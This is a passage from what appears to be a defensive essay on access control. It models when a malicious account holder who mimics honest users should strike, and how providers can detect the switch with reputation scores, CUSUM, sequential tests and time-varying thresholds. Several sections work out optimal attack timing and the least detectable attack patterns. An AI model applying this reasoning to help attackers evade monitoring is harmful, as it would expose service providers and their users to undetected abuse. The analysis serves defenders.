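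That conclusion applies only to the score. The simulation doesn't measure the harm done while the score is falling, or what the supplier gained from it. If each transaction covers one component, doubling the defect rate adds about 500 defective components over the second half. Doubling the rate is also a mild change compared with a strike. Because the penalty is the same for every defect, a component with a deliberate backdoor lowers its maker's reputation by the same fraction as one that simply fails.

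An account's low final score does not limit the damage done before the score fell. Suppose the provider in the running example starts each account at a score of 1, halves the score each time it catches an attack, and blocks the account once the score falls below 0.1, which takes four catches. With 25% of requests checked, a persistent attacker makes an average of 20 attacks by the fourth catch, and 16 of them succeed. At $10,000 per successful attack, the provider loses $160,000 on average, compared with $40,000 if it closes the account at the first catch. The final score would still be about 0.06 if each successful attack cost $10 million.

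Valapu and colleagues acknowledge the delay and suggest shortening it with a larger penalty, but this also lowers the reputation of suppliers with ordinary defects. At the harsher of two settings they compare, a supplier with one defect in 10,000 components loses about 40% of its normalized reputation over a million transactions. They recommend choosing the penalty so that a supplier with the industry's typical defect rate loses almost no reputation, but this also limits how quickly the score can react to a small rise in defects.

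These scores also depend on participants being unable to discard a bad record, for example by opening a new account. In the model in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a firm that can erase records cheaply gains almost nothing from a good reputation.

### Why reputations fade

Economists have studied the same problem from the perspective of the player whose type is hidden. That player's reputation is the probability others assign to the player being a *committed* type, which behaves well regardless of incentives. An honest user corresponds to the committed type, and a waiting attacker corresponds to a *strategic* type that imitates it.

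*Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) gives a simple example. A firm chooses high or low effort, and each of a series of customers chooses a high-priced or low-priced product. Low effort always pays the firm more in the current round. A customer buys the high-priced product only if the chance of high effort is at least one half. The firm has a small probability of being honorable, in which case it always chooses high effort.

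A customer who buys the low-priced product must think the chance of high effort is at most one half. If the firm then turns out to have put in high effort, the next customer applies Bayes' rule and divides the firm's reputation, the probability that it is honorable, by that chance, which at least doubles it. Starting from 2%, five such rounds raise the reputation to at least 64%, and customers begin to buy the high-priced product.

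By contrast, twenty clean requests from a waiting attacker did not change the provider's belief at all. High effort improved the firm's reputation because customers expected a strategic firm to avoid that effort at least half the time. A clean request is equally easy for an attacker and an honest user to send, so it doesn't surprise the provider. The firm example also shows that Bayes' rule can be right on average and wrong in a particular case, since a strategic firm can build the same reputation as an honorable one.

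In that example, customers learn exactly what the firm did in earlier rounds. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, examine what happens when they see only a noisy public signal of it, such as whether a product worked. They prove that a strategic player's reputation for being committed then disappears in the long run, with probability one, in every Nash equilibrium. The working paper of 2003, in which Cripps and colleagues set out the proof, has a long-lived player facing opponents who each play once. The player's type never changes, and the committed type follows the same rule of conduct in every round. The theorem also requires that:

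- every signal can occur after any action, so no single signal proves what the player did;
- opponents who watch long enough can work out any fixed action from the frequencies of the signals;
- opponents have a single best reply to the committed type's conduct, and a strategic player facing that reply would do better in the current round by behaving differently.

As long as the two types behave differently, the signals keep shifting the opponents' belief. But a belief that follows Bayes' rule must eventually settle. Writing *b* for the probability that the player is committed, Cripps and colleagues show that

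b · (1 − b) · (difference between the types' expected behaviour) → 0

So either the opponents learn the player's type or the two types end up behaving alike (pooling), and pooling can't last here. If opponents expected good conduct from both types, they would give their best reply to it, and one bad signal would hardly change their beliefs. The strategic player could then misbehave a little with almost no penalty. But many small lapses change the frequencies of the signals, which over time reveals the player's type.

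If opponents could see every action, a reputation could last forever, because a single lapse would expose the strategic player and might trigger a punishment severe enough to deter lapses. The theorem is compatible with an earlier result by the economists Fudenberg and Levine, who showed that a sufficiently patient player can earn nearly as much as if it could commit to good conduct. Their result concerns the average payoff seen from the start of the game. Rounds in the distant future contribute little to that average, so a reputation can be valuable for a long time even if it eventually fades.

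The third requirement is the most revealing for access control. A provider that can't commit to checking would stop checking an account it fully trusted, and a malicious holder would then attack, so permanent mimicry is not an equilibrium. If the provider instead commits to checking slightly more than 25% of requests, mimicry becomes the attacker's best choice and can go on indefinitely. The provider then never learns who is malicious, but it doesn't need to as long as the checks deter attacks.

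The requirement about signals can fail too. If the provider stops checking trusted accounts and the harm from attacks never appears in the record, both types of user leave the same record and the provider learns nothing more. The requirement that opponents play only once also fits a provider poorly, but *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships, Second Version* removes it by extending the theorem to an uninformed player who is also long-lived and has private beliefs.

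Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputation need some way to renew uncertainty about types, for instance by letting the type change over time. Account theft renews this uncertainty on a real service.

The theorem guarantees only that the opponents eventually learn the type, which can take a very long time. In the running example, with 25% of requests checked, an honest account triggers an alarm on 0.5% of its requests, and a malicious account that attacks once in 145 requests triggers one on about 0.63%. If the provider learned of attacks only through alarms and could not tell genuine alarms from false ones, it would need about 23,000 requests from a typical malicious account before the odds that it was malicious rose from 1 in 49 to even. By then the account would have made about 160 attacks, about 128 of them successful.

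## When the attacker strikes

An attacker who is still waiting has a clean record, just as an honest user does, so the provider can't use the record to tell them apart. But if the provider has some idea of what the account is worth to an attacker, it can estimate when the attacker would gain more by striking than by waiting longer.

Let V be what a strike would earn the attacker on average in this round, and V′ what it would earn in the next. To strike in the next round the attacker must still have the account, which happens with probability *s*. It also values later gains less than immediate ones, by a discount factor δ that is below 1. Waiting one round and then striking is therefore worth δ·s·V′ today, and the attacker waits while

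δ·s·V′ > V

Put as a growth rate, the attacker waits while the value of its access grows each round by more than

1/(δ·s) − 1

If δ·s is 0.95, this cut-off is about 5.3%.

In the running example, s could be that low if the provider were very strict. At a checking rate of 25%, one harmless request in 200 raises a false alarm. If the provider closed an account at every alarm, a malicious customer who sent ten harmless requests a round would keep the account for another round about 95% of the time. Honest customers would lose their accounts just as often, so few providers would go this far, and the real cut-off is probably lower.

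Now suppose that a strike would earn 1 unit today, and that this payoff grows by 10% a round until it reaches a cap of 10 units in round 25. Striking in round 25 is worth 10 × 0.95^25, or about 2.8 units today, compared with 1 unit for striking at once. Striking in round 24 is worth slightly more, about 2.9 units, because the payoff grows by only 1.5% from round 24 to round 25.

| δ·s | Growth needed to keep waiting | Best time to strike | Value today |
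|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0% | After 25 rounds | 7.8 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | After 24 rounds | 2.9 |
| 0.90 | 11.1% | At once | 1 |
| 0.80 | 25% | At once | 1 |

The attacker's behaviour changes abruptly when δ·s is about 0.91. Just above that it waits for 24 rounds, and just below it strikes immediately.

The rule compares only one round with the next, which is enough if growth slows over time but can give the wrong answer if access comes in jumps. An attacker whose access will stay at 1 unit for 20 rounds and then triple should wait, because 3 × 0.95^20 is about 1.08, more than the 1 unit it has now. If its access were only going to double, it should strike now.

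Growing access also weakens the deterrence described earlier. If an account's strike grows from $1,000 to $10,000 while its standing stays at $4,000, the strike earns $7,200 on average at a checking rate of 25%. The provider would have to check 89% of requests to deter it. The rate could stay at 25% only if standing also grew tenfold.

### When mimicry costs something

So far waiting has been free. If the attacker pays *m* for each round of mimicry, it compares δ·s·V′ − m with V, and the growth it needs in order to wait one more round rises to

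(1 + m/V)/(δ·s) − 1

With m at 0.1 units and access worth 1 unit, access must grow by 15.8% for waiting just one more round to beat striking at once. Growth is only 10%, but waiting 24 rounds is still better than striking at once. Looking one round ahead is again misleading, because the cost of mimicry stays the same each round while access grows in value. Over 24 rounds the expected cost is about 1.4 units in today's terms, which leaves the attacker with nearly 1.5 units, compared with 1 from striking at once. Mimicry has to cost about 0.13 units a round before striking at once is better.

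If a unit is $1,000, that is about $130 a round. At ten requests a round, an attacker would pay only $20 a round under the previous section's $2 charge per request, so the charge would do little to deter one who needs 240 requests to reach a strike worth nearly $10,000.

Mimicry can also benefit the attacker, since a malicious customer may have an ordinary use for the service. If honest use is worth *b* a round, keeping the account indefinitely is worth *b*/(1 − δ·s), or 20*b* when δ·s is 0.95. This value is one way to measure standing. If a strike always loses it the account, an attacker at the cap of 10 units would never strike when *b* is above half a unit.

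### The enemy who behaves like a friend

The waiting rule assumes that the defender's behaviour doesn't depend on the attacker's. In practice, the attacker can strike later only if the defender still trusts it then, so whether it waits depends on what the defender infers from its waiting.

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show that someone is reliable, so an agent becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services. An enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend until the stakes are high enough, and then to exploit its reputation. Sobel also concludes that the value of a reputation can sustain long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

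A small example shows how each side's reasoning depends on the other's. Suppose 60 of 200 accounts are malicious, each account can make two requests, and a strike on the second request earns five times as much as a strike on the first. A strike on the first request exposes the account, which then gets no second request. The provider can't check requests and serves one only if the chance of an attack is at most 20%.

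In equilibrium, 25 of the 60 attackers strike on the first request and 35 wait. If they all waited, a clean first request would leave the provider's belief that an account is malicious at 30%, and the provider would refuse every second request. If they all struck on the first request, any account with a clean first request would have to be honest, so an attacker who waited instead would earn five times as much. With the equilibrium split, 35 of the 175 accounts with a clean record are malicious, or 20%, which makes the provider indifferent between serving and refusing the second request. It serves that request one time in five, so waiting is worth the same as striking on the first request (ignoring discounting).

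So some attackers have to strike early, or a clean record would earn the others no trust. When attackers are rare, none of them has to. If only 2% of accounts were malicious, the provider would serve both requests even without that added trust, and all the attackers would wait for the larger stake.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) place Sobel's model among several in which one side first builds trust and then destroys it by exploiting it. Their own model applies similar reasoning to a known adversary. The target knows that a spy is hostile but can be wrong about the spy's capabilities, because the spy may have a secret source of intelligence. A spy with such a source avoids using it so as to appear ignorant, and the target responds by acting more openly on its own information.

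### Saving a surprise for the right occasion

The growth rule assumes that the attacker knows how its access will develop. But the value of a strike often depends on events that the attacker can't predict, such as a client uploading a valuable file. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) studies this problem for governments. A government can create a surprise with a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon, but using one usually risks revealing it. The government must therefore decide whether to take that risk now or wait for an event that may matter more.

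Axelrod illustrates the choice with a dice game in which the player waits for a high enough roll. The game's expected values fit rules under which the player wins twice the number on the roll it uses and pays the number on each roll it lets pass. Accepting any roll is worth $7 on average, waiting for at least a two $7.80, at least a three $8.25, at least a four $8, and at least a five $6. Waiting for a three or more is therefore best, while insisting on a six loses $3 on average. The player who insists on a six loses money because it pays more while waiting than it finally wins, and expensive mimicry loses money for the same reason.

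In this model the attacker's best policy is always to strike whenever the stakes reach a certain threshold. Axelrod notes that a threshold policy is not always best in a broader class of models based on Markov processes, where what happens next depends on the current state. The stakes depend on the resource as well as the event. Inside knowledge of tank operations, for example, is worth little in a battle fought mainly in the air.

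He concludes that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. He also concludes that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise. A likely reason is that people rely more on what they can observe well, so an opponent has more to gain by controlling what they see. A long, detailed log of harmless requests could make an access provider easier to surprise in the same way.

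### Stealth, persistence and a threshold for using a resource

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the 1979 model to attacks on computer systems. Their attacker has a resource that exploits a weakness in the target, and it knows the current stakes but only the probabilities of future ones. Two quantities describe the resource:

- *stealth* (S) is the chance that it will still work next time if the attacker uses it now;
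- *persistence* (P) is the chance that it will still work next time if the attacker holds back.

For an attacker with an account, persistence is *s* in the waiting rule. Stealth is the chance that the account survives a strike. In the waiting rule, this chance is zero.

Let *w* be the discount factor, *q* the chance that the stakes reach the attacker's threshold, and *g* the average gain when they do. The value of the resource then satisfies

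V = q·(g + w·S·V) + (1 − q)·w·P·V

and solving for V gives

V = q·g / (1 − w·P + q·w·(P − S))

Axelrod and Iliev consider a case in which the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. With persistence of 0.8, stealth of 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to use the resource when the stakes are 3 or more, and the resource then has a value of 5.77. They also suggest more skewed stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, because the most important international events matter far more than typical ones. The last column shows the results of the same equation for the skewed stakes.

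| When the attacker uses the resource | Value with stakes 1 to 6 | Value with stakes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 5.47 | 16.4 |
| At the five highest stakes | 5.75 | 17.8 |
| At the four highest | **5.77** | 19.2 |
| At the three highest | 5.43 | **20.3** |
| At the two highest | 4.58 | 20.0 |
| Only at the highest | 2.94 | 15.7 |

When the attacker uses the resource, its chance of surviving drops from P to S, which reduces its expected future value by w·(P − S)·V. Here the loss is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so the attacker takes a stake of 3 but not a stake of 2. With the skewed stakes, the loss is about 7.3, so the attacker passes up a stake of 4 and waits for a stake of 8.

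Persistence and stealth both make a resource more valuable, but persistence lets the attacker wait, while stealth favors using the resource sooner because the attacker loses little by doing so. In the computed case, if stealth rises from 0.4 to 0.7, it is best to use the resource whatever the stakes.

Getting better at tracing attacks to the accounts responsible lowers stealth, which makes a malicious account worth less. In the computed case, its value falls from 9.46 to 5.77 as stealth drops from 0.7 to 0.4. But the remaining attackers become more selective, so the provider sees fewer small attacks and may wrongly conclude that the threat has gone. Axelrod and Iliev argue that a defender shouldn't judge its vulnerability by what it sees at low or moderate stakes, because attackers may be saving their resources for higher stakes.

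When the stakes never vary, an attacker gains nothing by waiting and should use the resource as soon and for as long as possible. Criminals with stolen credit card data are one example. In the running example, every strike is worth $1,000, so a malicious customer who isn't deterred should strike in every round unless it expects its access to grow or a better opportunity to arise.

#### How well the cases fit

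Axelrod and Iliev discuss four episodes, including Stuxnet and Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four previously unknown software flaws at once. It probably had low persistence, since fixing any of the flaws might have disabled it, but it was stealthy enough to escape detection for 17 months. Their model predicts early use in a high-stakes situation, and this apparently happened. The attack on Saudi Aramco was not stealthy at all, but Axelrod and Iliev presume that Iran's leaders thought the stakes were high because they needed to show that they were not passive.

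Routine Chinese espionage is harder to explain, because the spies kept using their resources when little was at stake. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected those resources to expire soon, or expected poorly defended targets not to notice. The fourth case is a trade embargo rather than a computer attack. In 2010 China halted exports of rare-earth materials after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. China controlled 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, and Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used this resource too early. It had high persistence and very low stealth, so under their model, the best choice was to save it for a more important dispute.

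These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because nobody measured the stakes, stealth or persistence beforehand. We can count attacks whose timing fits as support for the model and explain the others by assuming that the attacker had different expectations or made a mistake. A proper test would estimate all three quantities before the attack. Axelrod and Iliev offer some starting points, such as the finding that researchers independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws in two web browsers over three years. A resource based on such a flaw would have persistence close to 1. For accounts, a provider could estimate persistence much more easily from the share of honest accounts that it closes by mistake.

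### One strike or repeated cycles

Sobel's enemy uses up its reputation when it strikes. If an account survives a strike, though, the attacker may be able to rebuild its record and strike again, as in the on-off attack in the previous section. It seems natural to expect an attacker to build a high level of trust, exploit it, and start over.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, find that such cycles usually gain nothing. They study a seller of refurbished phones who meets a new buyer in each period. The seller always describes good phones truthfully. When a phone is bad, the seller can admit it and lose the sale, or claim that the phone is excellent. Admitting a defect is like mimicry, and a false claim is like a strike, though a small one. Buyers see a public trust score *r* between 0 and 1, which the platform updates by the rule

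new r = (1 − ρ)·r + ρ·λ

where ρ is the speed at which the score moves. The value of λ is 1 when the seller admits a defect and 0 when somebody detects a false claim. After an undetected false claim, or after a good phone, λ equals the current score, so nothing changes.

The platform thus counts every honest admission but only some of the lies. If the seller lies about a share *u* of its bad phones, and a share γ of those lies come to light, the score settles at

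r = (1 − u) / (1 − u + γ·u)

With 30% of lies detected, a seller that lies about half of its bad phones gets a score of 77%, although its true honesty rate is 50%. Access logs can overstate honesty even more, because a provider often records a missed attack as a clean request. If the provider catches 20% of attacks, as in the running example, and an account attacks in half its requests, 90% of its requests would appear clean.

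#### Why a cycle gains nothing

In the standard case, 30% of the phones are good. A seller who never lies sells only those, or 30% of all its phones. One who always lies ends up with a score of zero and also sells to 30% of buyers. A seller who lies about half of its bad phones sells about 42%, because it calls 65% of its phones excellent and, at a score of 77%, 65% of buyers accept the claim.

Cycling can't improve on this if the score moves slowly. Arcaklioglu and Eksin treat credibility as a stock that the seller can build or use up. The seller's sales in any period equal what it would earn by holding the score at its current level, plus the value of any credibility it uses up, or minus the value of any it builds. Over a full cycle the score returns to where it began, so these gains and losses cancel out. That leaves an average of the earnings at all the levels the score passed through,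 which can't be higher than what the seller would earn by staying at the best of them.

If the score moves faster, a cycle could gain something, but at most an amount proportional to ρ. In simulations with ρ at 0.05, Arcaklioglu and Eksin compared a simple rule, admitting defects below a cut-off score and lying above it, with the best policy they could compute. Sales differed by no more than about 0.2%.

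Under the cut-off rule, the seller still lies about roughly half of its bad phones, but its trust score stays within a band only 0.05 wide. A provider that watched for large swings in trust scores would miss the lying.

#### Where cycles do pay

Arcaklioglu and Eksin find two exceptions. If the seller pays a fixed cost for each switch between honesty and lying, it prefers longer spells of each. In their simulations, a cost of 0.005 sales per switch made no difference, but at 0.01 the seller did best by letting the score move within a band of 0.05 before switching. A seller that can lie at random, at a constant rate, never has to switch and so avoids the cost.

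Seasonal demand is a better reason to cycle, because a seller can build credibility before the busy season and use it when each sale is worth most. When the value of a sale rose and fell by 50% over a season of 200 periods, a seasonal cut-off earned 5.4% more than a fixed one. The gain was 1.3% with a season of 400 periods and negligible with 1,000. Where the gain was significant, the score peaked a quarter of a season before demand did.

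This agrees with Axelrod and Iliev, whose attackers wait only when stakes vary. An access provider should therefore expect cycles where the value of an attack changes predictably, as in an online shop before the holidays. Elsewhere, an attacker who can survive being caught would probably do as well by causing a little harm steadily.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume that buyers take the seller's score as accurate. A buyer who knew the detection rate could calculate from a score of 77% that the seller really lies 50% of the time. With such buyers, the seller in the standard case sells 30% of its phones whatever it does, so it gains nothing by managing its score. The whole 41% advantage therefore comes from lies that the platform misses and buyers fail to allow for. A provider that knows its own detection rate can make the same correction, as long as the account behaves steadily.

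Reputations can rise and collapse in cycles even when buyers reason fully about the seller. This happens in earlier work by Liu and Skrzypacz, in which rational buyers see only a limited record. Arcaklioglu and Eksin contrast their result with that work.

The model also omits attackers who plan to abandon their accounts. Its seller maximizes average sales over an unlimited future, so a one-time gain from running down its credibility does not count, even though it can be large. In the simulations, a seller who ran its score down from 0.95 to 0.77 made about 7 extra sales, equal to 17 periods of normal sales. A seller who planned to abandon the account could run the score down much further. Each lie in the model also earns at most one sale, whereas a waiting attacker may be saving its credibility for a single request worth more than all its earlier ones combined.

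### Patience, stakes and what the attacker knows

All these models assume that the attacker cares only about its average gain. In the growth example, suppose the attacker has a 5% chance of losing its account each round and doesn't discount later gains. Waiting 24 rounds then gives it a 29% chance of about 9.8 units and a 71% chance of nothing. A cautious attacker might well prefer a guaranteed 1 unit. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its gain, for example, it should strike at once, since each round of waiting raises the square root by 4.9% but carries a 5% risk of losing everything. Axelrod acknowledges that his model ignores this kind of caution, along with the chance that a player runs out of money while waiting.

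An attacker's patience also depends on how often good opportunities arise. If the risk of account closure is the same each month, an attacker who sees a good opportunity every week can more easily pass one up than an attacker who sees one every year. Axelrod makes this point about wartime and peacetime. An attacker in a quiet service may therefore accept smaller stakes than one in a busy service.

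Axelrod's assumption that the stakes are known is more realistic for attackers on a computer service than for governments. A malicious customer can often see what its account can reach, and may know from the provider's documentation when it will be able to reach more. But Axelrod also assumes that the stakes don't depend on anyone's decision to use the resource, and a provider can change them. He mentions treaties on staged withdrawals, in which negotiators can keep the stakes of each stage roughly equal so that neither side has a good moment to break the agreement. A provider can similarly limit how much an attacker gains from any single request, a defence that a later section covers.

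Axelrod and Iliev model a defender who doesn't respond to the attacker, and they say a fuller treatment would need game theory. If attackers wait for high stakes to strike, the obvious response is to check more requests when stakes are high. An attacker who expects this would lower its threshold and accept smaller opportunities that are less closely guarded.

The waiting rule also assumes that the attacker knows its chance of keeping the account, which depends on the provider's policy. Keeping that policy secret can encourage an attacker to wait. Suppose an attacker who doesn't discount future gains thinks its chance of surviving a round is equally likely to be 90% or 99%. In the growth example, waiting 24 rounds is worth about 4.3 units to it. If it knew the chance was 94.5%, the average, waiting would be worth only about 2.5. Almost all the value comes from the possibility that the provider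 is lenient, and each round the account survives makes that seem more likely.

A change of policy can also set off the strikes it was meant to prevent. If the provider announces in round 10 that access will grow no further, every attacker who was waiting only for more access should strike immediately. Each would get 2.6 units instead of the 9.8 it was waiting for, but the provider would face all of them at once.

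## Detecting the change from honest use to attack

Even if a provider can't predict an attack, it can watch for signs that one has begun. Once an attacker stops mimicking honest users, its pattern of requests often changes, with more downloads, failed logins or alarms from random checks. In statistics, *quickest change detection* is the problem of noticing such a shift quickly without raising too many false alarms.

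### Adding up the evidence

The standard method, which the statistician Page published in 1954, starts from two probability distributions. One describes an account's requests before the strike and the other describes them afterwards. Suppose bulk downloads make up 20% of an honest account's requests and 40% of an attacker's requests after the strike. The detector gives each request a score:

score = ln(probability after the strike / probability before it)

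A bulk download scores ln(40/20), or +0.69, and any other request scores ln(60/80), or −0.29. The detector adds each score to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score)

This total is the *cumulative-sum* statistic, or CUSUM. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level.

| Request | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk download | +0.69 | 0.69 |
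| Other | −0.29 | 0.41 |
| Other | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| Other | −0.29 | 0 |
| Bulk download | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bulk download | +0.69 | 1.39 |

An honest account's scores average about −0.09, so its total keeps returning to zero. After the strike, the scores average about +0.10, so the total tends to climb.

The floor at zero makes the method useful against an attacker who waits, because it keeps a long clean record from offsetting later attack requests. Without it, 1,000 honest-looking requests would bring the total to about −92, and the attacker could send almost 900 requests after the strike before the total even returned to zero.

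The alarm level determines how often honest accounts trigger false alarms. For an honest account, the ratio of the two probabilities averages 1. Starting from any given request, the chance that the accumulated ratio ever reaches 10,000 is therefore at most one in 10,000. A ratio of 10,000 corresponds to a total of ln(10,000), or about 9.2, so an alarm level of 9.2 gives at most about one false alarm per 10,000 honest requests.

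The average score after the strike measures how much information each request carries about the change. Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its unit is the nat. Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025), in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, restate a result that Lorden proved in 1971:

detection delay ≈ ln(mean number of requests between false alarms) / information per request

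As false alarms become very rare, no other rule has a shorter delay at the same false-alarm rate. With 0.1 nats per request and one false alarm per 10,000 requests, the delay is ln(10,000)/0.1, or about 92 requests.

| Information per request | Delay with one false alarm per 1,000 requests | Per 10,000 | Per 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.1 nats | 69 | 92 | 138 |
| 0.01 nats | 691 | 921 | 1,382 |

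Reducing false alarms from one per 10,000 requests to one per million lengthens the detection delay by only about half, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average number of requests between false alarms. A provider with many honest accounts needs false alarms to be this rare. If the 9,800 honest accounts in the running example each sent ten requests a day, one false alarm per 10,000 requests would still mean about ten a day. The delay depends far more on how much information each request gives for distinguishing attack from honest use, and a tenth as much information makes the delay ten times as long.

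### Prolonged misuse and single strikes

A delay of 92 requests is acceptable when each harmful request does little damage. Suppose an account starts copying a customer database, and each request costs the provider $10. The detector raises the alarm after about $920 of damage. If the account would otherwise have made 5,000 requests, the detector has prevented about $49,000 of damage.

The alarm does not protect against a single request that costs $10,000, because the provider suffers the whole loss on the first request and an attacker who then leaves never sends the other 91 that the alarm would need. One request can trigger the alarm by itself only if it is about 10,000 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. Few harmful requests are that distinctive, particularly when the attacker chooses them to look ordinary. The provider therefore has to inspect such requests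 before serving them, at the cost per check worked out earlier.

In the running example, combining weak signals makes false alarms much rarer but delays detection. With 25% of requests checked, the alarm rate is 0.5% for an honest account, as before, and 20% for one that attacks every time. An alarm therefore scores +3.69, and a request without one scores −0.22. Starting from zero, the total reaches 9.2 only after three alarms within 11 requests, which happens to an honest account about once in 180,000 requests, compared with once in 200 for a single alarm. By the formula, detection takes about 16 attacks, compared with an average of five when the provider acts on the first alarm. If each successful attack costs $10,000, few providers would accept the longer delay if they could investigate the first alarm instead.

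The same detector is useless against an account that attacks once in 145 requests. Such an account raises hardly more alarms than an honest one, so each request provides only about 0.00017 nats of evidence. The formula gives a delay of 55,000 requests, much longer than the 10,000 between false alarms. The detector would usually close the account by accident before it had real evidence against it.

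### When the attacker chooses the hour

So far the alarm level has been constant. But the previous section showed that attackers have reason to wait for high stakes, and a defender who knows when the stakes rise can make its detector more sensitive then.

Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, analyse this as a commitment game. The defender sets the detector's threshold. A low threshold gives quick detection and many false alarms, and a high one gives the reverse. The attacker knows the threshold, picks the hour at which to start, and continues until the detector finds it. The defender's loss is

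cost of investigating false alarms + damage between the start of the attack and its detection

One example covers 24 hours in a water network where an attacker tampers with pressure sensors. The damage in each hour is proportional to the demand for water. When each false alarm adds 7 units to the defender's loss, the best fixed threshold gives a detection delay of 5 hours, the attacker starts in hour 10, and the total loss is 171.30. When each false alarm adds 8 units, the defender accepts a delay of 6 hours, the attacker starts in hour 9, and the total loss rises to 181.86.

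A time-varying threshold does better, even though Ghafouri and colleagues charge the defender 10 units for each change.

| | Fixed threshold | Time-varying threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 6 hours all day | 23 hours up to hour 11, 1 hour in hours 12–15, 3 hours in hours 17–23 |
| Attacker's best starting time | Hour 9 | Hour 13 |
| Damage before detection | 99 | 39 |
| False alarms and threshold changes | 82.86 | 99.88 |
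| Total loss | 181.86 | 138.88 |

The time-varying threshold cuts the total loss by about 24%. In this example, the reduction comes from less damage, although Ghafouri and colleagues motivate the threshold as a way to avoid false alarms during quiet hours. The combined loss from false alarms and threshold changes rises. The defender has fewer false alarms during quiet hours but accepts more at midday, when it makes the detector very sensitive.

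An attacker can't easily escape detection by starting early. In the model, each hour has its own detection delay, and the detector finds an attack in the first hour when the attack has lasted at least as long as that hour's delay. An attack that starts in hour 5 therefore goes unnoticed until hour 12, when the delay drops to one hour.

Ghafouri and colleagues find the best schedule by setting a ceiling on damage, then working backwards from the last hour to choose the thresholds that add the least loss while keeping the damage from every possible attack below that ceiling. They repeat this for each possible ceiling and choose the schedule with the lowest total loss. As the loss from each threshold change increases, the best schedule varies less, and at 45 units or more per change it is a fixed threshold.

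The size of the saving depends on the detector being poor. The fixed-threshold figures imply a false alarm in about 43% of hours, so adjusting the threshold had a lot to gain. The model also treats the delay as a fixed number of hours and assumes that the attacker stays until detected. An attacker who needs only one hour would attack at the peak and leave, and only a delay of zero would catch the attacker in time. In the example, a delay of zero causes false alarms 95% of the time.

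An access provider could apply the same idea to individual accounts. It might lower the alarm level for an account when a client uploads a valuable file and raise it again when the file is gone.

### A fixed trial period or a decision at every request

Some providers watch new accounts for a set period and then decide whether to trust them. *A Network Security Classification Game* (Bao, Kreidl and Musacchio, 2012) compares this with a rule that can decide after any request.

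In one game, a defender sees a series of attacks from one source and must decide whether the source is a spammer or a spy. A spammer mostly attacks the mail server and hits the file server 10% of the time. A spy wants the file server but can mix in attacks on the mail server to look like a spammer. The spy chooses one rate of file-server attacks and keeps to it. The defender loses 1 unit for each file-server attack the spy makes while the defender watches, and 10 units if it mistakes a spammer for a spy. If it mistakes a spy for a spammer, the spy can continue forever.

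Suppose the defender commits to watching a fixed number of attacks and 1% of sources are spies. If the defender expects a cautious spy, telling spies from spammers takes so long that it does better to call every source a spammer. The spy then attacks the file server every time. If the defender expects a spy that hits the file server about 37.5% of the time, it watches 17 attacks before deciding, and the spy's best rate drops abruptly to about 27%. At that rate, watching is no longer worthwhile, so the game has no equilibrium without randomization. Bao and colleagues find no such equilibrium in most of the cases they compute, but they do find an exception.

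The alternative is the *sequential probability ratio test*. After each attack, the defender updates its belief that the source is a spy. It clears the source if the belief falls below a lower limit, identifies it as a spy if the belief rises above an upper limit, and otherwise keeps watching. An equilibrium usually exists under this rule.

| Share of spies | Spy's rate of file-server attacks | Defender clears the source when its belief falls to | Defender identifies a spy when its belief reaches |
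|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.4% | 0.7% | 77.3% |
| 10% | 14.6% | 3.2% | 69.8% |

In the first row, the defender clears a source after two or three consecutive mail-server attacks, which lets roughly half the spies through almost immediately. The defender would need to see seven consecutive file-server attacks to identify a spy. Spies are so rare in this case that the defender gains little by watching longer. When one source in ten is a spy, the defender clears a source only after about 23 consecutive mail-server attacks, and the spy behaves almost like a spammer.

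When the defender decides at every request, the spy no longer switches abruptly from honest use to attack, because it cannot rely on a fixed period of observation. If it attacks heavily, the defender stops watching sooner.

Both versions are weak against an attacker who can wait, because the defender's decision is final. Bao and colleagues assume that the spy keeps the same rate after the defender has cleared it, but they acknowledge that a spy who knew it had been cleared would attack the file server every time. A waiting attacker would do the same after any trial period. A cumulative-sum detector avoids this problem because it never clears an account and only resets the total to zero while it keeps monitoring the account.

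### The best disguise for a harmful pattern

An attacker who knows that the provider is watching can shape its behaviour both before and after it starts attacking. Bao and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that a spy who wants a certain average number of file-server attacks over a period is hardest to distinguish from a spammer if it attacks the file server with the same probability each time, independently of what came before. Bursts and regular spacing both give the defender extra evidence.

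Kazari and colleagues solve a more general version. They consider a service that recommends actions to several users, such as a map service that suggests routes to drivers. An adversary takes over the recommendations to harm one user, who can observe only how well each trip turns out. The adversary chooses when to start and how to change the distribution of outcomes. The user wants to notice quickly so that they can stop following the recommendations.

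For a given average harm, the adversary is hardest to detect if it multiplies the normal probability of each outcome by e^(−θu) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here u is how good the outcome is for the victim, and θ sets the strength of the attack. Bad outcomes become somewhat more common and good ones somewhat rarer, but no new outcomes become possible.

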